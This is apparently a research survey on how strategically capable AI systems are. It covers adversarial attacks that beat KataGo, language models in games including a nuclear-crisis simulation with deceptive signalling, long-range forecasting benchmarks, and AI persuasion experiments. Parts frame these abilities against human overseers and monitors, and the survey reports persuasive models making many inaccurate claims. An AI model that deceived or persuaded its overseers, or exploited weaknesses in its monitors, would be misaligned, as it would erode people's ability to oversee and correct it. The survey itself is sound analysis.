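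In Perolat and colleagues' matching pennies example, both players start from a reference strategy of showing heads 99.9% of the time. By the end of the first round, one player shows heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Repeated rounds provably converge to the equilibrium of the original game, where each player shows heads half the time. DeepNash applies the method with a large neural network, so in Stratego it reaches an approximate equilibrium at best.

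DeepNash plays Stratego at an expert level, though short of superhuman. Over two weeks in April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site. This put it third on the site's rankings, with a rating of 1,799 for the year against the leader's 1,868. It also won more than 97% of its games against other Stratego programs.

Later programs have achieved stronger results with much less computing. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduces Ataraxos, which beat the most decorated Stratego player in history by a large margin and used orders of magnitude less computing than earlier attempts. Unlike DeepNash, it searches during play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a real-time strategy game that was trained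 in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, which correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 points by the Elo formula. Over 256 games, the first opponent evidently didn't find a weakness serious enough to win the match.

None of this shows how exploitable these programs are. Measuring exploitability exactly requires finding the best possible reply to a program's policy, which Perolat and colleagues say is computationally infeasible in Stratego. A match against a human champion tests only the replies the champion thinks of.

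### How a weak player beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They trained it only on its own moves from their games, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When this adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It therefore had a much more accurate model of its opponent than KataGo did, since KataGo modelled its opponent as a copy of itself.

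The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did no search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and this adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

Another adversary, trained against the patched program, lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo's network wrongly rates as safe, and then captures it. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits per move, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of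 the game, often until one move before the capture.

This adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. By the working definition of superhuman capability, KataGo is therefore superhuman against professionals but subhuman against this adversary, because a competent amateur would do better against the adversary from the same starting position. Some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, which may be true of ordinary opponents.

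One of Wang's colleagues, an expert Go player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a head start that would normally make a professional certain to win.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the trick was already under way. This defense worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same version, even when KataGo searched more deeply.

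In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of that repair and tried two others. One trained a program over nine rounds. In each round, an adversary looked for an attack and the program then learned to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each repaired program.

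| Repair | Repaired program's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the known trick, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on the known trick, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on the known trick, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

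The 91% result came from a different trick. The other attacks were variations on the ring, and Tseng and colleagues note that a human who understood one variation would have little trouble with the rest. Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, they suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself has the same blind spots as its opponent, so it may never learn that they matter.

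The repairs did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. In the nine-round training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The repaired programs lost because the adversary could keep learning while they stayed fixed. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program as attacks happen, so that it could learn from a loss more as a human player does.

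It isn't clear how widely the result applies. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, and both papers name methods that aim for an equilibrium, such as DeepNash's, as possible remedies. Still, the Go results make it risky to assume that a program has no fatal, easily exploited weakness because it has repeatedly beaten champions.

### Language models as players

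Each program described so far was trained for a single game. Language models are more interesting as strategists because the same model can play chess, negotiate a contract and write an email, but they are much weaker players. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues) tested 13 of them in more than 800 games of chess. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at human amateur level, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

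Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform that Google DeepMind helped to set up in 2025, ranks language models by having them play one another. It opened in August with a knockout chess tournament for eight models. OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, beating xAI's Grok in the final, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. A knockout is a poor way to rank players, since o3 met only three of its seven rivals. The organisers' full ranking used more than 40 matches per pairing, with no outside tools and no check on whether a move was legal. Google had planned more than a hundred matches per pairing, according to its article *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

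*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings on Game Arena, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. Elo ratings measure strength only relative to the other players in the pool, so these ratings show that newer models beat older ones but not how the models compare with people. Game Arena also added poker and the social deduction game Werewolf, on the grounds that real decisions are rarely made with complete information.

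Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 leading models play 20,000 hands of poker at ten-seat tables, and GPT-5.2 got the highest rating. No human professionals took part. Much uncertainty remained after Pluribus's 10,000 hands, so small gaps between the models' ratings probably don't mean much.

A language model could also use a specialized program to choose its moves. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to write poker programs, which then competed at six-player tables, and Claude 4 Sonnet's programs did best. A model that plays chess like a beginner can run a chess engine if it has access to one, so tests without tools may understate what an agent could do in practice. This only helps if an engine exists or the model can write one, and nobody has an engine for negotiating with a particular customer.

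Li and colleagues built a war game, the Strategic Tactical Agent Reasoning benchmark (STAR), to test planning and speed together. Two language models command identical units on a 15-by-15 hexagonal grid, and each sees only part of the map. Every model plays every other. The turn-based version includes 14 models and sets no limit on thinking time. In the real-time version, which includes 18, the battle continues while a model thinks.

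Kimi-K2-Thinking, which reasons at length before acting, won all of its turn-based games and finished first. In real time it won 21% and came 17th of 18. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which answers without extended reasoning, won 23% of its turn-based games and 73% of its real-time games, where it came second. The version of that model with extended reasoning won 50% of its turn-based games and 42% in real time.

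Li and colleagues conclude that better reasoning is associated with winning, but that models which excel at isolated reasoning tasks do not always win against an opponent. The turn-based results support the first claim, since both pairs of sister models did better with extended reasoning. The second claim is plausible but rests mainly on the real-time results, which show that slow models lose when time is short. The paper doesn't compare the game rankings with scores on static tests, which would have been the direct way to check.

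The sample also seems small. The paper doesn't state the number of games, but five of the 14 turn-based win rates are exact thirteenths, which is what one game against each of 13 opponents would produce. The Elo ratings also look unsettled, because they imply that Kimi-K2-Thinking should score about 84% against the last-placed model, though it never lost a game.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games over 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at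 once, so each had to predict the other's choice rather than react to it.

Claude won 8 of its 12 games against rivals, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. Deadlines changed the picture completely.

| Model | Wins–losses, no deadline | Wins–losses, with deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents learned they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it sometimes escalated sharply just before time ran out. In one game, Claude had a large lead on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won outright.

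Claude had been the best forecaster in the open-ended games, missing the opponent's actual move by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000. It predicted GPT-5.2 well until GPT-5.2 had a reason to behave differently. KataGo had a similar problem. Its assumptions about the opponent held in ordinary games but failed when someone had found a way to exploit them. A strategist has to consider both what an opponent has done so far and what it would do if its incentives changed.

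These are only a handful of games. If deadlines had made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would still have fallen in the deadline games about 3% of the time. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios could explain part of the effect. No humans played, so the results can't show whether the models are better or worse than people at crisis strategy. The models in STAR, in Payne's games and on the Game Arena boards all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well play better.

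### What games leave out

The rules of Go are fixed, so KataGo only has to plan for an opponent who places a stone or passes. The supplier's customer, by contrast, can bring in a rival bidder, take the dispute to court or ask a regulator to ban the clause. An overseer can change the rules partway through the contest. Planning then has to cover moves that nobody has listed in advance, which tree search was not designed to do. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go, and that warning applies to AI agents and to any AI tools used to monitor them.

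Game programs can also replay a game any number of times. Straka and colleagues' simulator runs more than 40 million frames of Generals.io per second on one graphics processor. KataGo's adversary could lose many games while it learned, and KataGo didn't change its play in response. The supplier, by contrast, might negotiate with a given customer once a year, and after a disastrous first attempt the customer might not negotiate again. A developer could build a simulated customer for practice, but an agent trained that way might become very good at exploiting the simulation's mistakes. Practice against an accurate copy of the customer would be far more useful, but most human opponents can't be copied.

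Finally, the rules of a game define winning. Self-play works because every game of Go ends in a result that the program can learn from. The supplier has to decide whether a higher price is worth annoying a customer, and it may not learn the answer for years. Payoffs outside games are also rarely zero-sum. Each of Payne's games produced a winner, including two that ended in knockout nuclear strikes on the final turn, but a government in the same position would have to ask what such a victory was worth. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing.

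## Long-range judgement, and whether more intelligence keeps paying

Even after several years, a supplier may be unable to tell whether pushing a customer to accept a higher price was worth it. The customer may have merged with a rival by then, and nobody will be able to say what a gentler approach would have earned. Beyond some point, more intelligence may add very little to this kind of long-range judgement, and good human teams may already be close to that point. If so, an AI that reasons better than every human might not plan better than every human organisation.

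### How forecasts decay with distance

Barak and Edelman argued for such a limit in 2022. They expect a forecast's error to grow with its distance in time until it levels off at the error of some simple rule, such as assuming that next year will be average. A sophisticated model can easily beat the simple rule at short range, but its advantage eventually disappears. In weather forecasting, for example, simulating the atmosphere on a large computer is most useful for forecasts of days to weeks, and its advantage over much simpler methods shrinks further out.

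The cause is that small differences at the start grow into large ones. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every month, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches some level *E*. If the error starts at *e*, the forecast is useful for this many months:

$$T = \log_2 \frac{E}{e}$$

With a starting error of 1% and a limit of 50%, the forecast lasts about 5.6 months. Starting with a tenth of that error extends it to about 9 months, and starting with a hundredth extends it to about 12. Each tenfold reduction in starting error adds the same 3.3 months.

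Barak and Edelman expect AI to outperform human engineers by much more than it outperforms human chief executives, because a ten-year strategy depends on competitors, customers and governments that nobody can predict that far ahead.

Their curve has a plausible shape, but it is a sketch, and the argument depends on where the curve flattens. In geopolitics, skill seems to help at fairly long range. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study, by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, of "superforecasters", the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. So if there is a plateau, regular forecasters at 60 days are well short of it.

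Some things are also easier to predict over years than over days. Most of the people who will retire in 2040 are already at work, and a ten-year lease fixes a company's rent for ten years. A planner can choose strategies that rely on such facts, or keep its options open and revise the plan as it learns more.

Even a small advantage can matter if it applies often enough. A firm that makes the right call 52% of the time has about a 62% chance of being right more often than wrong over 100 independent decisions, and about an 89% chance over 1,000. This helps a trader more than it helps a chief executive, who makes only a few major decisions in a career.

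Another objection, from a commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay, is that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that gives it a large advantage, so a sceptic has to rule out all of them. An argument about average returns to intelligence can't settle whether such a strategy exists.

### The cognitive scores of leaders

Barak and Edelman support their case with data on Swedish men, including their scores on army entrance examinations, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

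| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
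| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Politicians and chief executives earn more than the professionals but score lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They accept that companies might in theory do better with cleverer chief executives, but find it implausible that firms paying so much for leaders would keep overlooking this.

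These data show that Swedish society doesn't pick its leaders mainly by test scores, but they are much weaker evidence about whether intelligence helps a leader. Doctors are nowhere near three standard deviations above the mean either, yet few people would conclude that intelligence matters little in medicine. Medical schools select students by examination, while voters and company boards also care about ambition, contacts and likeability. Finding out whether intelligence improves leadership would require comparing the results of more and less intelligent leaders in similar jobs.

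The figures for chief executives are slight evidence against Barak and Edelman's view, because average scores rise from 0.4 to 0.85 as companies get larger, and pay nearly triples. Running a larger company presumably involves more people and longer plans, and Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to matter less in those conditions. And data on humans can't show what would happen far above the human range.

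### Training an AI to plan over many steps

Barak and Edelman also think that long plans are hard to learn. Suppose a system takes *H* actions in a row and gets a reward only at the end, and any action might lead to a dead end from which the reward is out of reach. They make the argument in words. If each step has the same independent chance *q* of a dead end, it comes to this:

$$P(\text{useful signal}) = (1-q)^H$$

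If each step has a 5% chance of a dead end, 60% of attempts at a 10-step task produce something to learn from. For a 100-step task, only 0.6% do, so the system needs about 169 attempts on average to get one that does, which would take the supplier about 169 years at one negotiation a year.

Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it widely to train language models to solve mathematics problems, write software and carry out multi-step tasks, and the length of the tasks that models can complete has grown quickly.

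This progress is consistent with the formula and shows that developers can change its inputs. A language model has already learned from human writing what sensible behaviour looks like, so it starts with a much lower *q* than a system that acts at random. If *q* falls from 5% to 0.5%, a 100-step task is about as learnable as a 10-step task was before.

Developers can also break up *H*. Suppose they can check the work after every 10 steps and restart from the last good checkpoint. At a *q* of 5%, each stage takes about 1.7 attempts, so the whole 100-step task takes about 17 short attempts instead of 169 long ones. Software is well suited to this because a computer can run tests at each stage and restore an earlier version. A company that has spent its research budget on the wrong product can't undo that choice and try again, and it may not discover the mistake for years.

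Long-range forecasting is easier to train than long-range action. A forecast about next year is a single answer, so *H* is small even though the wait is long. Developers can avoid the wait by using questions about the past. They can give a model a snapshot of old information, score its forecast against what happened, and wipe its memory before the next attempt, as Hindustan Times notes. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that the startup Mantic used reinforcement learning to raise an open model's score on past questions from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A model that has already seen the answers can score misleadingly well on past questions, so results on future questions are more convincing.

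Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI could learn strategy on the job instead, because a worker takes in roughly 2 million tokens (short pieces of text) a year, while an AI might train on a trillion. They equate the trillion to 5 million years of work, although the division gives 500,000. With either figure, most of what such a system knows would come from its training. But a new chief executive also arrives with decades of general knowledge, and success in the job often depends on a few facts about the company and its competitors.

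### How much error is irreducible?

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument when they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at geopolitical forecasting. They think geopolitical forecasts have a high irreducible error, which no skill can remove because outcomes are partly random, and that trained people are already close to that minimum.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, makes the idea precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event's probability, given everything anyone could know, is *p*, then a forecast of *f* has this expected score:

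$$\mathbb{E}[(f-y)^2] = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

Here *y* is the outcome. The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If a government has a 70% chance of winning an election, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected score of 0.21. Someone who says 80% has an expected score of 0.22. The difference is so small that it would take a great many elections to tell the two forecasters apart.

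Scott Alexander, in his reply for AI Futures Project, accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be the human level. Someone writing in 1980 would have set that limit at the level of professional pundits. Tetlock, who began studying political forecasting in the 1980s, found superforecasters who did better, and Metaculus later developed better ways of combining many people's forecasts. Alexander compares Narayanan and Kapoor's claim to seeing that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. He concedes that they chose their example well, and that forecasting may not have much room left for improvement.

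In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had never meant irreducible error to be a fixed number. It depends on the available data, and better polling leads to better forecasts. In the election example, suppose a new poll is equally likely to show that the government has a 90% chance or a 50% chance. The irreducible error is then the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17 instead of 0.21.

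This accounts for Alexander's history, since superforecasters and better tools could have raised human performance without contradicting the claim. But it also makes the claim harder to test, because a forecaster who reads more can lower the error that looked irreducible to everyone else. The question is then whether an AI can find and use information that a trained team would miss.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that more intelligence mostly does not keep improving long-range judgement. Huge amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage in chess, but they regard the computation involved in forecasting as fairly simple, so they think trained teams with simple tools can come close to the best possible accuracy.

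Computation could matter a lot in forecasting, through reading rather than through searching ahead as a chess engine does. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen says a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travel. No single step is difficult, but human forecasters don't have time for all of this analysis and have to use judgement instead.

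### AI against the best human forecasters

The most direct tests of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction come from Metaculus, which has pitted a team of its best forecasters, called Pros, against a team of the best AI systems on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results, where a negative score means the AI team did worse.

| Quarter | AI team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
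|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The Pros led every time, and the gap showed no sign of closing over that year. The more recent *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a tournament of 173 AI systems on 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the questions as a team and again won the comparison with the ten highest-placed systems.

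ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a more favourable picture of AI. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), and GPT-4.5, the best model without special tools, had 0.101. That gap of 0.02 wasn't trivial, since a forecaster who scored 0.02, where 0 is perfect, would typically be off by about 14 percentage points. Based on the trend, the institute projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

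By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several models to break up each question, search for current information and produce a forecast. It was also the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

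"Indistinguishable" here means only that the test didn't detect a difference, which doesn't rule one out. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so a gap at least this large would appear about 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The superforecasters' predictions also dated from 2024, and the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. It says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

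Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are essential to how they normally work. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection holds for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was mainly about teams. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters still led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 as recently as spring 2026. On that scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

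Good Judgment also worries that some systems copy the current market price, which ForecastBench shows them. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared every entrant with those prices. As of 11 August 2026, 442 of the entrants with enough resolved market questions had done worse than the price, and none had clearly done better after the analysis corrected for testing 527 forecasters at once. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

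If neither the best AI nor the best humans can clearly beat the market, the market price may be close to the limit of what anyone can know, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor. Alternatively, there may be too few resolved questions to detect a modest advantage, especially after such a strict correction.

In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, with humans third and fourth. The questions all resolved within about four months. They included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship, and the price of Brent crude oil. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the right answer for longest. This rewards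 constant updating as well as good judgement, and software can keep checking the news without getting tired.

Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning system with less than 150 hours of work and a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Most of the skill presumably came from language models that anyone can buy access to, or luck played a large part. In the cup that ended in spring 2026, Metaculus's own simple AI entrant had come 33rd against 1,130 humans.

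The cup ranks entrants separately, so the AI didn't have to beat the pooled judgement of a professional team, and the humans who enter aren't necessarily the world's best. Beating the Pros as a team is a higher standard, and no published result shows an AI meeting it. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but the evidence against it has grown quickly. In early 2025 the best AI systems were clearly behind, and by September 2026 they were finishing at the top of open tournaments.

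Some AI forecasters also trade with real money, which is a more strategic test because every profit is a loss for someone who was trying to avoid it. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the cup, had gained 6% since June on $100,000 at the prediction market Kalshi. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That is the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what a typical AI trader would earn.

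### From forecasts to plans

Even an AI that beat every human team at these questions might not be the best strategist. Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Four months is long-range only by the standards of forecasting tournaments, while Barak and Edelman's argument concerns plans that take years.

AI systems will give forecasts over longer periods. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether a new project to end respiratory infections would halve the rate of colds by 2040. After about five minutes it answered 7%, citing the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and decades of failed vaccine research. The reasoning looks sensible, but nobody can score the answer until 2040, and even then a single forecast would be very weak evidence of the system's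 accuracy.

A planner also needs conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an outcome is if the planner takes a particular action. If the supplier knows that a customer has a 30% chance of leaving next year, it still needs to know how raising its price would change that chance. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were improving but still behind the top superforecasters.

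Correct conditional forecasts can still mislead a planner. Suppose customers usually leave after price rises, but suppliers mostly raise prices when they are already in trouble and their service is getting worse. Then a price rise predicts that customers will leave even if it doesn't cause them to. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

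Skilled forecasters can also share a blind spot. Alexander points out that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. They usually start with how often similar things happened in the past and adjust slightly, which works badly when the past is a poor guide. Long-range strategy often depends on noticing such cases.

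### Eight years at a battery company

Allen and McDonald tested longer-range decisions more directly by having 34 language models run Back Bay Battery, a business school simulation in which the player manages a battery company for eight years. At first, an established battery technology brings in about 80% of revenue and a new one brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between the two technologies.

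Sales of the old technology fall around the fourth year whatever the player does. The new one can grow very fast, but only after several years of steady investment that reduces profits. A player who ignores it ends up with a shrinking company, and one who switches too early runs out of money. The simulation can also fire players for repeated losses or badly wrong sales forecasts.

Allen and McDonald scored each run on total profit, total revenue, and revenue from the new technology in the final year. They rescaled each measure from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best and took the average:

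$$C = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{x_k - \min_k}{\max_k - \min_k}$$

They also renamed the company and its products, because models might have read about the simulation during training. When asked about Back Bay Battery by name, four of six models could explain how to win, but none could give useful advice about the renamed version.

OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the average of 249 MBA students playing for the first time. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the students, even though they were stronger on other benchmarks. They made good profits but neglected the new technology, and GPT-5's stated reason for cutting its research was the long lead times.

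The models may have had a different goal rather than bad judgement. The instructions didn't tell them whether to pursue profit or growth, and two of the three measures reward growth, so a model that successfully aimed for profit would lose points. Allen and McDonald tested this explanation by telling the models to focus on the emerging technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, so a misunderstood goal can't be the whole explanation. The same instruction made o3-mini do much worse, because it overspent on the new technology and was fired.

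The stronger models did badly even though better strategies were available, some of which weaker models found. That looks more like a bias towards the existing business, which later training could remove, than the limit Barak and Edelman predicted, where extra intelligence stops helping with long-range decisions because the world becomes unpredictable. This simulation is deterministic, so the same decisions always produce the same results. The newest models in the study date from late 2025.

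The comparison with the students is also rough. They played outside class and had been taking a course on this sort of disruption, which probably helped them. The simulation represents competition through news events and falling prices, with no rival company that studies the player and responds. A model could learn to time the switch to a new battery perfectly in the simulation and still lose to a real competitor who anticipated the move and switched first.

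## Persuasion

A ten-minute conversation can change someone's mind, whereas a real battery company's strategy takes eight years to play out. Researchers can therefore test persuasion on thousands of people and compare AI systems with skilled humans on the same task. In 2026, AI systems beat championship debaters at changing strangers' political opinions by text chat. This makes persuasion one of the best candidates for a superhuman strategic skill outside games, although an overseer is probably much harder to persuade than a stranger with nothing at stake.

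### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers first measure what each person believes, for example by asking how strongly they agree with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then assign people at random to talk with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discusses something unrelated. Afterwards everyone answers the same question again. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so the persuader's effect is roughly the difference between their final averages:

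$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{persuaded}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose both groups start at 40, the persuaded group finishes at 55, and the control group finishes at 42. The effect is 13 points rather than 15, because people would have moved 2 points anyway. An average effect of 13 could mean that persuasion moved everyone by 13 points, or that it moved a fifth of people by 65 and the rest not at all. Which of these happened matters a lot to anyone trying to persuade one particular official.

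Opinions are the easiest thing to measure, and people lose the least by changing them. Suppose the customer in the contract negotiation, who will pay at most £120,000, tells the supplier's agent that £110,000 sounds fair. The customer loses nothing by saying so. Signing at £110,000 commits the customer to spend money but still leaves them better off than having no deal. Signing at £130,000 would go against their own interest. An AI could be very good at getting the customer to call a price fair, yet no better than a human at getting them to sign at £130,000.

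### Changing opinions

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

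When GPT-4 had this personal data, the odds of greater agreement were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked it. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 26% to 161%. An 81% increase means that, excluding ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64% of the time (1.81/2.81). Without the personal data, the odds were 22% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

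The peer-reviewed paper originally claimed that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026), after a corrected calculation raised the p-value for the comparison from 0.04 to 0.07.

A much larger experiment suggests that personal data add little to persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Tailoring the conversation to the person added 0.43 points on average, and no tailoring method added more than 1 point. These figures come from the preprint, and *Science* published a later version.

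The size of the model mattered somewhat more. Ten times as much training computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in scale and different only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. As in bargaining, targeted training can make up for a model's small size. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used its choice at every turn. This raised the effect of a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the older GPT-4o.

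Of the eight instructions tested, the most effective was to supply facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective.

When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When one model was told to fabricate information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive.

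### AI against expert persuaders

Some earlier studies found AI more persuasive than humans, while others found the opposite. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of this disagreement to context. The human persuaders in these studies were often ordinary members of the public. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations with human persuaders, leading AI models or a control chatbot.

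| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

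The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

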